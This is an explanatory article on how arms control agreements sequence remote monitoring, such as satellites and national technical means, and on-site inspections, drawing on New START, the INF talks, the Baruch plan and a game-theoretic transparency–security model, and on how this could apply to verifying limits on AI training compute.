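# The order of remote and on-site verification in arms control and AI compute agreements

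## What verification measures are and what it means to order them

In arms control, verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. States have verified limits on nuclear missiles, chemical weapons and nuclear tests for decades, and researchers have more recently asked how verification might work for agreements that limit the development of artificial intelligence. The evidence can come from remote sources, such as satellites and seismic stations, or from inspectors on site. If an agreement uses both, the parties have to decide the order in which to use them.

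The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 report for the US Congress, divides verification into several parts. Treaty language defines what counts as compliance. Monitoring systems collect data, analysts use the data to assess the other side's forces, and political leaders decide whether that assessment shows a violation and what to do about it. Monitoring is therefore only one part of verification. No treaty is completely verifiable. The usual American test has been whether the United States could detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and offset the threat. Because this test depends on timing, the order of the measures directly affects whether an agreement passes it.

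### A ceiling between two states

New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, is close to the simplest real case. It limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads counted on them, and a total of 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers.

For example, the owner of a missile base under such a treaty records in a shared database how many missiles are there, their serial numbers and how many warheads each carries. The other side's satellite photographs show the silos and any new digging, but they can't show how many warheads are on a missile beneath a closed silo door. So inspectors sometimes arrive at short notice, pick one missile and count the objects on its front end. Each object has its own cover, which hides its design but still allows inspectors to count it.

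A count that matches the database proves nothing about the other missiles. Ten visits a year to bases are too few to check every missile, as the Congressional Research Service points out. The visits deter false entries in the database because the owner cannot know in advance which missile the inspectors will choose, so any false entry might be exposed.

### The families of measures

Other agreements use the same few kinds of measure in different combinations, which depend heavily on what is being limited. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2009), the basic question is whether the prohibited items are big, fixed and hard to hide, or small, mobile and easy to hide. The measures also differ in how much the monitored state has to agree to.

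A **declaration** is a state's own account of what it holds. It starts with an exchange of data and continues with notifications when something moves or changes. It provides no independent observation, but it gives every other measure a claim to test. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that even a dishonest declaration helps, because the state has to lie in detail. If Russia reports its missiles base by base, a visit to one base can disprove the report, whereas only someone who already knew about many of the bases could disprove a national total. Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 1,700 notifications in the first eleven months.

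**National technical means** (NTM) are a state's own systems for collecting information from outside another state's territory, such as reconnaissance satellites, radars and seismic stations. They can detect large or energetic things, such as silo construction, submarines in port, missile flight tests and underground explosions, but are much worse at detecting what is inside buildings. Collection doesn't require the observed state's consent, and the United States and Russia would run these systems with or without a treaty. A treaty can still make NTM more effective. Article X of New START obliged each side not to interfere with the other's NTM or use concealment that impedes them. Accepting these obligations is a much smaller concession than admitting inspectors.

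Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, use **cooperative technical means** for measures in which the monitored state actively helps the other side's remote sensors, whereas under NTM it only has to refrain from interfering. The 1991 START treaty, New START's predecessor, included such a measure (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *START I Treaty*). On request, a side had to open the roofs of its shelters for road-mobile missile launchers and park the launchers beside the shelters or halfway out of them, starting within 12 hours. Each side could make seven requests a year for displays of launchers or bombers. A satellite could then count launchers at a place and time that their owner had not chosen. The monitored state consents first by accepting the rule when it joins the treaty, and again each time it carries out a display the other side requests.

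**Installed monitoring** consists of cameras, seals, sensors or network devices that stay at a site by agreement and report or record with no inspector present. They monitor continuously but cover only narrow facts, such as whether anyone has opened a container. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, seals containers and films storage areas. Baker explains that if the seals and recordings show no access since inspectors last counted the material, that count still holds and they need not repeat it. The host has to consent to installation, maintenance and, if the device transmits, data leaving the site.

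A **routine inspection** is a visit to a declared place under a schedule or quota, and it requires no suspicion of a violation. Inspectors can count items, read serial numbers, measure, weigh and take radiation readings. New START allowed 18 such visits a year, ten to operational bases and eight to places such as storage depots and repair facilities. The host consents to routine visits when it joins the treaty, but it keeps much control over each one, usually by escorting the inspectors and checking their equipment. A **baseline inspection** is an early visit that confirms a party's first declaration, so that later monitoring can rely on it.

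A **challenge inspection** takes place at short notice when one party suspects another of a violation, and it can reach nearly any location, declared or not. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team is due at the point of entry, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. This is the most demanding measure in the list because a state consents in advance to visits whose place and date it cannot predict. **Managed access** makes it less demanding by letting the inspected state shroud equipment or log off computers, since access that demonstrates compliance can also expose unrelated secrets that an adversary could use. The state must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden item is unrelated to the suspected violation.

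### Two things that "remote" can mean

People use "remote monitoring" for both satellite photographs of a data centre and readings from a power meter inside it, since an analyst can examine either from an office. The satellite needs nobody's permission, but someone has to enter the building to install the meter, confirm that it measures the right cable and perhaps return to check for tampering. The Federation of American Scientists lists deploying cameras, seals and measuring equipment among the reasons that international inspectors visit nuclear facilities.

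Published classifications disagree on where such devices belong. The Congressional Research Service counts sensors on the other country's territory as a form of on-site inspection. Baker puts the International Monitoring System, which monitors for nuclear tests, under national technical means (NTM), although states agreed by treaty to build it. *A new look at the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* puts the system at 321 stations in four networks, which detect seismic waves, underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive particles. It is clearer to use "NTM" only for what a state collects with its own equipment, and to treat anything that stands on another state's soil by agreement as installed monitoring.

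A plan to start with remote checks and send inspectors later is coherent if the remote checks use satellites. If they use devices inside the other side's buildings, somebody has to enter those buildings before the first reading arrives, so the plan begins with an on-site visit.

### Four senses of order

"Order" is just as slippery, and arguments about whether inspections should come early or late often mix up separate questions.

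An agreement can require on-site inspections to begin before its limits take effect, at the same time, or afterwards. Under New START, inspections could begin 60 days after the treaty entered into force, but the limits became binding only after seven years. Until then, inspectors could check what each side had declared about its forces.

**Escalation from a suspicion to a visit.** This sequence starts with a signal from remote monitoring. In the nuclear test ban's design, as described in *Putting the CTBT into practice*, an international data centre picks events out of the sensor readings and sends bulletins to governments, whose own analysts examine anything worrying. A government with serious concerns may then request an inspection. The **trigger** is the evidence or decision that moves a case from remote monitoring to a visit. Under the test ban treaty, states should first seek clarification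 whenever possible, but they keep the right to go straight to an inspection, according to a clause quoted in Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024). Remote evidence usually has to be followed by some further step. Allan Krass's 1985 study for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, held that satellite photographs and seismograph readings are at best useful for identifying suspicious activities.

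Within a single visit, inspectors commonly start with the least intrusive technique that might answer the question. Under *Inspection of Covered Objects, Containers, Launch Canisters, Vehicles, and Structures*, an annex on START inspections, they examine a supposedly empty road-mobile launcher from outside and may look further only if the outside view is inconclusive. Inspectors under the nuclear test ban treaty would have a limited set of techniques for up to 25 days, according to the CTBTO, the organisation that is to carry out the treaty. They would then move on to everything except drilling unless the treaty's Executive Council stopped them.

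Verification measures can be **phased in over the life of an agreement**, over a period of years, as trust or experience grows. Morić and Korda propose that the United States and Russia begin by reaffirming their old limits, resuming data exchanges and notifications, and not interfering with each other's satellites. Cooperative displays would follow, and on-site inspections would return only when relations allow. Baker finds a similar pattern in the history of nuclear verification, where all the strongest systems came after weaker ones.

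The four sequences can differ within a single agreement. The test ban treaty has not entered into force, but if it did, a state could demand a visit soon after a suspicious tremor, without years of confidence-building first, and the visit would still start with the less intrusive methods. Similarly, a government that refuses inspectors during the first years of an agreement might still accept them after a suspicious satellite image. When a government says "not yet" to inspections, negotiators need to find out which sequence it means.

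### Compute as the thing to be verified

Proposals for AI agreements apply most of this vocabulary to computing. A **training run** is the long calculation that produces an AI model, in which chips process huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. The largest models are trained in an **AI data centre**, a site that holds thousands of specialised chips along with their power supply, cooling and networking. **Compute** means either the chips or the number of operations they carry out. A **compute threshold** is a number of operations above which an agreement requires a training run to be declared or monitored, or forbids it. Operations are counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The most powerful systems of 2024 took about 10^25 FLOP, according to *Verification methods for international AI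 agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024).

Verification proposals often focus on compute because it is the most physical ingredient of AI development. Algorithms and data can be sent across borders as files, whereas chips are made in identifiable factories, pass through customs, draw a great deal of electricity and give off heat. Wasil and colleagues base several of their detection methods on these traces. Baker concentrates on training with very large numbers of specialised chips because verification looks relatively tractable there. A known weakness of this approach is that more efficient algorithms need fewer operations to reach the same capability, so systems that a fixed compute threshold was meant to cover gradually fall below it.

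An agreement could limit data centres, training runs or both, and verifying each limit takes different evidence. The number of operations in a training run equals the number of chips, times the operations each chip sustains per second, times the length of the run in seconds. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, 10,000 chips reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days, and 1,000 chips reach it in about 290. An outside estimate of a data centre's size or power draw gives some indication of its capacity, much as a count of silos does for missiles. It does not show whether the operator used the chips that month for one forbidden run or for thousands of permitted jobs.

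To find that out, a verifier needs evidence from inside, gathered by inspectors or by the hardware itself. Wasil and colleagues consider chips that would automatically send a notice of unauthorised use, which amounts to monitoring installed at the factory. Baker expects that confirming that such mechanisms are present and intact would still require inspections.

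## Why access is costly: the trade-off between transparency and security

A state that provides evidence from inside a site gives up some security. An inspector who visits a missile base to count warheads also learns something about its layout, guards and state of repair. States have refused inspections for this reason even when they had nothing forbidden to hide, and their refusals limit the measures an agreement can include.

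*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) presents a formal model of this problem. Arms races are expensive, so two rivals should both gain from an agreement that gives them the same outcome without the spending, yet such agreements are rare. Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of secret cheating is only part of the explanation, because a state can prove that it isn't arming by letting the other side look wherever it wants. In their account, states don't allow this because access that shows compliance can also reveal things an adversary could exploit (the **transparency–security trade-off**). American intelligence officers recognised the problem early in the Cold War. A 1951 CIA estimate, which Coe and Vaynman quote, described protecting American secrets and compelling Soviet disclosure as "largely contradictory" objectives.

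### The players and their choices

In the model, two states bargain over a dispute. The arming state could build a new weapon, and the monitoring state wants to prevent it. The game runs over many short periods. In each one, the monitoring state either offers a settlement or takes a costly action, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. If it makes an offer, the arming state chooses whether to be open or closed to monitoring and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leads to conflict. If the arming state accepts, it decides whether to invest in the weapon. An investment may fail in any given period, but once it succeeds, both sides know and the arming state can demand better terms.

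While the arming state is closed, the monitoring state relies on what it can collect without that state's cooperation, from satellites, spies and intercepted messages. If the arming state opens up, the monitoring state can also use inspectors, agreed overflights or reports. This raises the chance of detecting an investment in arms, but it may also improve the monitoring state's prospects in a war or an arms race. In the model, monitoring can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman note that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain, since the monitoring state might punish a rival that had complied.

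Without a deal, the arming state stays closed and invests in arms, and the monitoring state either tolerates this or responds with force or weapons of its own. Under a deal, the arming state refrains from arming, and in return the monitoring state offers it better terms. In a **closed deal**, the monitoring state relies only on what it can collect from outside. In an **open deal**, the arming state also allows cooperative monitoring. Either kind of deal collapses if the monitoring state detects cheating.

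### How much detection a deal needs

A closed deal is possible if, and only if,

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- δ is the weight that the states give to the next period relative to the present one, between 0 and 1.
- λ is the chance that one period of investment produces the weapon.
- τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects an investment that has not yet succeeded.
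- S is the surplus, meaning the value that the two states save between them by avoiding arming and conflict. It is also the most that the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance.
- k is the cost of investing for one period.
- W is what the arming state can expect once it has the weapon, and V is what it can expect if the deal collapses before then. W − V is therefore the gain from arming.

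The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain minus the cost. The left-hand side is the expected loss. A cheater forfeits the reward S if its cheating is discovered, either because the weapon appears (λ) or because the monitoring state detects an attempt that has so far failed (τ(1 − λ)).

As an invented example, let δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, k = 0.2, S = 2 and W − V = 8. The temptation is −0.2 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 8 = 0.56. The expected loss is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 2, or 0.19 + 1.71τ. For the loss to at least equal the temptation, τ must be at least 0.37 ÷ 1.71, or about 0.22. The deal therefore fails if outside monitoring detects 10% of attempts per period, because the expected loss is only 0.36, but it holds at 30%, where the loss is 0.70.

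A 22% chance of detection in each period is enough for a security agreement here because arming takes several periods, and the cheater risks being caught in every one. A state that kept investing would get the weapon before being caught about one time in three if the chance were 22%, and slightly more than half the time if it were 10%.

The required minimum depends heavily on the weapon. If the chance of success per period doubled to 0.2 and nothing else changed, the monitoring state would have to detect about 62% of attempts. If the gain from arming fell from 8 to 5, detecting about 5% would be enough. Coe and Vaynman give the example of a state skilled in nuclear technology. An agreement that allows it a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one that allows it none, because a few secret weapons would change the balance of power much more if it were allowed none.

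### The ceiling on openness

If outside monitoring falls short of the minimum, the arming state has to open up. An open deal must still deter secret cheating, and it must meet a further condition:

1 + δA − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here A is the value to the monitoring state of starting a conflict while its rival is open. The right-hand side is the total value the two states have to divide over the whole game, with each period worth 1. The condition ensures there is enough to keep both states in the deal. The monitoring state must prefer the deal to exploiting what it has learned, and the arming state must prefer it to expelling the inspectors and then arming. A rises with openness, and the ceiling is the level of openness at which the condition fails.

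Suppose, in the same example, that the total is 20 and that without a deal the monitoring state can expect 12 and the arming state 6, which leaves the surplus of 2. Successful arming would raise the arming state's 6 to 14. The condition then holds only while A is below about 13.4. Suppose also that A is 12 when detection is at the 10% that outside monitoring provides, and that the arming state loses whatever the monitoring state gains from further openness.

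If each extra ten percentage points of detection are worth 0.5 to the monitoring state, the maximum safe level of detection is about 38%. The minimum needed to deter cheating rises from 22% to about 26%, because the monitoring state now needs a larger share to stay in the deal and has less to offer as a reward. Any level between 26% and 38% can support an agreement. If each ten points are worth 2, the maximum drops to about 17% and no level works, because any monitoring strict enough to deter cheating would also give the monitoring state a reason to attack.

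Coe and Vaynman prove that if openness revealed no militarily useful information, some level of imperfect monitoring would always support a deal, however tempting the weapon. This result depends on their assumption that unrestricted access would make detection certain, which is easier to accept for missile factories than for weapons that a small laboratory could make.

The minimum access needed to verify an agreement depends mainly on what is being limited. It is high for anything small, quick to produce or similar to civilian goods. The most access a state can safely allow depends more on what other secrets are nearby. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the fuel for nuclear weapons, with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Fissile material is produced slowly, in a few large plants. Building the weapons takes less activity, which a state could disguise as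 conventional explosives testing at any of many military bases. Inspectors would have to visit those bases, where they would see far more that was unrelated to the ban than at the plants.

### From the trade-off to the usual order

States watch each other from outside with or without an agreement, so relying on that monitoring adds little or no new risk. This is the main argument for the usual order, in which the designer of an agreement first works out how much outside monitoring can detect. If that reaches the minimum the deal needs, inspectors would expose secrets without making the deal any more viable. If it does not, the parties should allow only enough access to fill the gap. In the example, outside monitoring that detects 30% needs no supplement. Where it detects 10% and the minimum is 26%, access has to supply the other 16 points, and any further access would reduce security without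 any benefit.

This is an order of preference and does not determine when each method should start. If outside monitoring is inadequate when the limits take effect, the parties need access from that day. Postponing inspections until relations improve would leave the limits without adequate verification in the meantime.

A neutral inspectorate could in principle avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state had complied, but the inspected state would have to trust that its adversary had not infiltrated the inspectorate. The United States reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspectorate in Iraq.

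### Warships, aircraft and armies between the world wars

Coe and Vaynman test their theory on several historical negotiations. Between the world wars, the great powers discussed limits on warships, aircraft and armies, but agreed only on warships. The Washington and London naval treaties restricted the size, total tonnage and gun calibre of large ships, and held back naval competition until the mid-1930s without inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers would report it long before it was ready to fight. In 1932 the British Admiralty considered inspection "clearly unnecessary" for establishing the number of ships or the size of their guns. Spies could not tell whether a ship was slightly over its tonnage limit, but a violation that small hardly mattered.

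Aircraft and armies were harder to watch. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to military ones, and conscription let a country expand its army quickly. Inspectors could have dealt with both problems, and British and French officials believed that Allied supervision of German disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles had worked. France insisted on similar inspections in any agreement on air or land forces, but Britain refused. The Admiralty warned that some British stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. American officials feared that inspections would reveal too much to Japan about the defences of the Philippines.

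These documents support the theory, although the British case does not quite match the model. In the model, secrets matter because a rival could exploit them in a war or an arms race. When British ministers discussed inspection in 1933, they worried instead about what would be learned by France, which Britain had promised to defend against Germany. Inspectors would have revealed that Britain could do little to keep that promise, and France might have lost confidence in its partner.

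A different explanation is that states wanted to limit offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. Coe and Vaynman found little support for it in the conference transcripts or in internal British and American papers. Governments could not agree on which weapons were offensive, and each tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

The parties could also have changed what they were trying to limit. Coe and Vaynman point out that a ban on all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones, would have been easier to verify from outside, because nobody would have had to tell an army lorry from a commercial one. But the parties would then have lost every civilian lorry and tractor.

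### From the 1964 freeze proposal to SALT I

In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their bombers, missile defences and longer-range missiles at existing levels, with extensive on-site inspections. The Soviet government rejected the inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman's evidence, American officials did not want them either. Checking a ban on new re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere, might have exposed details of American warheads and of the devices that help them get past defences. The officials decided that such inspections were against American interests, but that they could not assess Soviet compliance without them. In the model's terms, the minimum transparency needed for verification exceeded the maximum that security allowed.

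The two countries signed SALT I, the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in 1972. It was similar to the freeze proposal but had no inspectors, because American officials now trusted satellites to detect violations. The negotiators also switched to limiting launchers, since satellites could reliably count silos and missile submarines but not the missiles themselves.

This comparison supports the explanation less clearly than Coe and Vaynman suggest. Their appendix dates SALT I to 1979, fifteen years after the freeze proposal, but it was signed in 1972, only eight years after. American photographic satellites had been in orbit since 1960, so their explanation must depend on improvements in satellites and growing confidence in them. The appendix acknowledges that the Soviet Union also had another reason to refuse in 1964, because a freeze would have left it permanently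 behind in numbers. It had largely caught up by 1972.

### "Anytime, anywhere" in the INF talks

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated all American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range. Satellites could not verify this reliably, since the missiles were relatively small and their launchers could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections, with almost unrestricted access to any site connected with missiles. Soviet officials refused because they believed inspectors would use the visits to study the weaknesses of Soviet weapons.

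The American government then had to consider what the same rule would mean at home. Soviet inspectors could have learned about stealth technology, advanced radar and industrial processes. Officials nicknamed the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have entitled Soviet inspectors to visit a Kellogg's cereal factory. The CIA recommended giving up on-site inspections altogether.

In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States proposed narrower access. Inspectors would monitor a single production plant, where a sensor at the exit would identify banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. American officials knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they judged the remaining chance of detection high enough. Of all the cases, this one comes closest to the workable range in the model, because the negotiators reduced exposure while keeping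 most of the detection.

The Soviet change of position is harder to explain this way. By 1987 Soviet negotiators were offering to let inspectors inside the missile plants, which was more than the United States wanted. Some of these offers may have been bluffs, but internal papers from 1986 show that Soviet officials were seriously considering inspections. That August the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest political body, discussed inspections of conventional forces. The chief of the general staff objected that foreigners would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were, but the politicians outvoted him. They had come to think that inspections would embarrass the army without affecting the balance of power.

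Coe and Vaynman interpret this as a reassessment of the trade-off, from severe to mild. Domestic politics could explain it just as well. New leaders overruled a military that had been protecting its own reputation, and the change on the Soviet side was mostly one of opinion.

### Better sensors also spy better

SALT I suggests that better sensors lead to more agreements, but Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argued that this holds only for sensors that work from outside a state's territory. When a state has to admit a sensor, a more capable one can also collect more information unrelated to the agreement.

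Whether a host accepts monitoring depends largely on what Vaynman calls demonstrable control, meaning that both sides can confirm what a device does and does not collect. The host can choose a human inspector's route and confiscate the notes, but it can't find out what the inspector remembers. A fixed camera with an agreed resolution and field of view is easier to accept. Proving the limits of a newer device may require its owner to reveal how it works, which can itself be a military secret. Older, well-understood equipment therefore has an advantage in inspections even when it performs worse.

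Vaynman applied this reasoning to four technologies, including small satellites, drones and 3D printing. She expected small satellites to make agreements more likely, because they improve outside monitoring and require no access. Drones could also help with outside monitoring, but an inspected state would struggle to confirm that a drone or swarm had recorded only what the agreement allowed. 3D printing would make weapon parts easier to produce in secret, but it also leaves digital records that a state could show to inspectors.

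Vaynman was most pessimistic about artificial intelligence. She expected it to speed up the analysis of satellite images, but also to make inspections more worrying, since the host could not know what an adversary's software might infer from a harmless-looking detail. More capable systems would probably increase this worry, because it comes from the secrecy of the algorithms and the power of the analysis. AI could also help states fake images. These are predictions, as only satellites among the four technologies had a record in treaty monitoring when she wrote.

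Vaynman's article adds another reason to begin with remote monitoring, which is that it can reduce how much later inspections give away. Inspecting a base normally reveals its location, but a visit reveals less if commercial satellite images already show the base. Vaynman recommended that governments first look at what publicly available, non-intrusive tools can verify, and that rivals develop any AI tools for inspections together so that both understand the tools' limits.

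### Uncertainty about the rival

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state does not need to trust its rival, because sufficient monitoring would deter even a hostile one. *Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman 2026) gives beliefs about the rival a much larger role. Monitoring has downsides, so a state sees little point in signing anything if it is 90% sure its rival wants to cheat. If it is 90% sure the rival will show restraint, it can manage with an informal understanding. Vaynman argues that formal agreements become more likely when a state is less sure of either outcome.

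This produces two paths to an agreement. On the **hedging** path, states that used to rely on informal restraint become less sure of each other and sign a formal agreement with light monitoring, such as exchanges of information. On the **risking** path, states that used to expect cheating begin to think cooperation might work, but they will try it only with intrusive verification in case they are wrong.

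Vaynman traces the uncertainty to domestic upheaval, including changes of leader and public unrest. After a change of leader, the other side's old assessment may be out of date, whether the new leader is better or worse than the last. Her book opens in September 1987, during the INF talks, with American officials arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate. Soviet advisers had meanwhile been trying to interpret President Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. The book combines cases like this with a statistical analysis of a dataset of about 225 agreements since 1713.

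On the risking path, the parties demand inspectors at the start because they don't trust each other, which runs against the idea that verification should grow gradually with trust. Baker's history of nuclear verification seems to support that idea, since the strongest systems followed weaker ones. Both accounts can be true, because the INF Treaty required intrusive inspections from the beginning but came fifteen years after SALT I. Vaynman also examines whether the SALT experience, relative power, learning from earlier talks or a Soviet wish to reassure the United States could account for the INF Treaty. Her theory is compatible with the trade-off here, since uncertainty about new leaders helps to explain why the two sides reached a deal in 1987 and not in 1983, while the trade-off explains why they settled on narrow access.

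### Domestic politics and the choice of cases

Earlier scholars recognised that fear of espionage hindered arms control, but many saw domestic politics as the greater obstacle. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic disputes over verification are bitter only because inspections reveal sensitive information. If they didn't, a government could satisfy its hawks by accepting as much monitoring as they wanted. This argument works for hawks whose real concern is undetected cheating, but is less convincing for those who want military superiority. Coe and Vaynman answer that even those hawks should prefer to get superiority as cheaply as possible, but an armed service or a weapons manufacturer may not regard military spending as a cost.

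Public negotiating positions are poor evidence for either view. Coe and Vaynman report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse. Internal documents are more reliable, but few Soviet ones are available. Analysts also risk circular reasoning if they call the trade-off mild whenever a government accepts inspectors.

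Comparing the same government's behaviour in different settings is the best way to tell whether it resists inspections to protect secrets or for other reasons. In 1959 the Soviet Union agreed to on-site inspections in Antarctica, where they did not threaten its military secrets, although it was refusing them at home. In 1991 the United States opposed stronger monitoring of the ban on biological weapons, mainly to protect its own biodefence programme. In both cases the government's position depended on what inspectors might see, which is hard to attribute to ideology or habit.

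Coe and Vaynman chose cases that differ widely in period, weapons and countries, and note that the arms races in these cases account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, not how much of the spending states would have avoided without the trade-off.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 weapon technologies, intended as a complete list for the modern era, to avoid selecting cases. It rates each technology on how easily observers can distinguish its military from its civilian uses, and on how widely it is used across the armed forces and the economy. Technologies need more monitoring when their military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, and inspectors are more likely to come across unrelated secrets when a technology is widely used.

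States have reached almost no agreements on technologies that have many uses and whose military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart, such as drones, cyber weapons and space weapons. Military and civilian nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but nuclear technology has few uses, and states have accepted intensive inspections of it. Long-range missiles have few uses and are easy to distinguish from civilian technology, so negotiators had the widest choice of verification methods for them.

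The pattern fits the theory well and comes from a much broader set of cases. However, the ratings are still qualitative judgements, and Vaynman is an author of all four studies. Anyone rating the technologies today also knows which of them ended up under a treaty, which could easily influence how hard each one seems to verify.

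## Whether inspection comes before, with or after the limits

Two states can agree on how much access inspectors should have and still disagree about when inspections should begin. If inspections begin before the limits apply, the inspected state reveals information while its rival still has all its weapons, and the rival could use that information and then abandon the deal. If the limits come first, each state gives up weapons before anyone has checked that the other is doing the same. Starting both together spreads the risk, but the parties must then agree on how much inspection should accompany each reduction.

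This choice arises in proposals for phased AI agreements, but governments first argued over it in 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb.

### The Baruch and Gromyko plans

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented the United States' proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium and thorium, and would license and inspect the rest. Under *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once this system was working effectively and punishments for violators were in place. The authority's charter was to set out the stages of the transition, but Baruch gave no dates.

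Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons. They would destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (1946). A committee would study how to ensure compliance.

A study for Congress by Wu (1972), also called *The Baruch Plan*, traces the American position to the Acheson–Lilienthal report, from which Baruch took much of his proposal. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, pointed out that the United States had demobilised and relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. Giving up the bomb in one step would therefore leave the Soviet Union stronger. Dean Acheson, who led the committee, also saw the stages as a test, in which the United States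 would go no further if other countries showed bad faith in the first stage. President Truman told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm against it.

The technical consultants who drafted the report were reluctant to include stages. They accepted that the transition had to be orderly, but thought it bad tactics to write distrust of other countries into the plan. Time's *International Safety in a Package* describes leading senators' fear that even a staged transition would release atomic information in its early stages, before any real safeguards existed. Senator Arthur Vandenberg got Truman to promise that this would not happen.

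The Soviet government had reason to see the American stages as one-sided. Under the Acheson–Lilienthal report, the authority would first survey and control the world's uranium and thorium, which would have taken foreign officials into Soviet territory, while none of the initial steps affected American bomb production. If the arrangement then collapsed, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium deposits and gained nothing. The United States would still have the only operating plants and the people who knew how to run them, which the report presented to American readers as a reassurance. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, asked Truman to imagine how the situation would look if only Russia had the bomb, and urged a treaty with "a definite sequence of events" in a letter published as *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence* (Wallace, 1946).

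Gromyko's order had an equally serious flaw. The convention provided no way to find out whether the United States had destroyed all its bombs, or whether another country was secretly building some. Soviet negotiators acknowledged that a second agreement, on control, might never follow. According to *Atomic Energy Control* (N.Z. Press Association), Gromyko told a committee in July that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation could guarantee control. The telegram *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (Smith, 1946) called the Soviet plan "thoroughly disingenuous" and said it obscured the basic issue of inspection.

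A later argument about the word "destruction" shows why a ban on bombs needs some control from the start. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed an amendment simply to destroy finished and unfinished weapons. The American delegate replied that the real danger was the nuclear fuel, which would remain after the bombs were dismantled. Both sides agreed that nobody should destroy the fuel, so a state could have dismantled every bomb and kept the material to make new ones. According to Wu, the delegates could not agree on a definition of "destruction".

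The Soviet position on inspection changed between 1946 and 1952. In October 1946 the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, an adviser to the delegation, warned that his country appeared to oppose verification altogether. The following month, according to documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Soviet negotiators later accepted periodic inspections of declared facilities, but proposed almost no means of finding secret ones. In January 1952 they proposed that the ban and international control take effect at the same time, on condition that the control body did not interfere in any state's domestic affairs. By then the two sides were closer on timing, but they still disagreed about what inspectors would be allowed to do.

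A better sequence would probably not have produced an agreement in 1946. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his bombs either. The failure is therefore weak evidence against either order. But two governments that sincerely wanted a deal would still have faced the risks that each side described.

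### Weapons destroyed and weapons kept

By 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union both had large nuclear programmes and publicly supported "general and complete disarmament", the abolition in stages of nearly all armed forces. John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, negotiated principles for this disarmament with the Soviet diplomat Valerian Zorin. In July the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told McCloy the Soviet view of inspection.

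Khrushchev told McCloy that monitoring before disarmament would be nothing but intelligence gathering, according to the Soviet record by Usachev and Sukhodrev (1961), *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy*. Khrushchev apparently feared that the Americans would find fewer weapons than they expected and lose their reason to disarm. His fear was well founded, since in September 1961 American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25, far below earlier forecasts.

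Khrushchev wanted each stage of disarmament to have its own monitoring, limited to what the parties had promised for that stage. Once disarmament was complete, inspectors could go anywhere, since no military secrets would remain. Until then, he would accept them at rail junctions, ports and airfields, but not at missile bases while the United States kept bases abroad.

The *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* (Zorin and Stevenson, 1961), which the two governments published on 20 September, set out a sequence of stages with time limits. The parties would move to the next stage only after deciding that they had carried out and verified everything in the previous one, and that any additional verification needed for the next was ready. No stage could give any state a military advantage. Inspectors would have access without veto to all places "as necessary for the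 purpose of effective verification".

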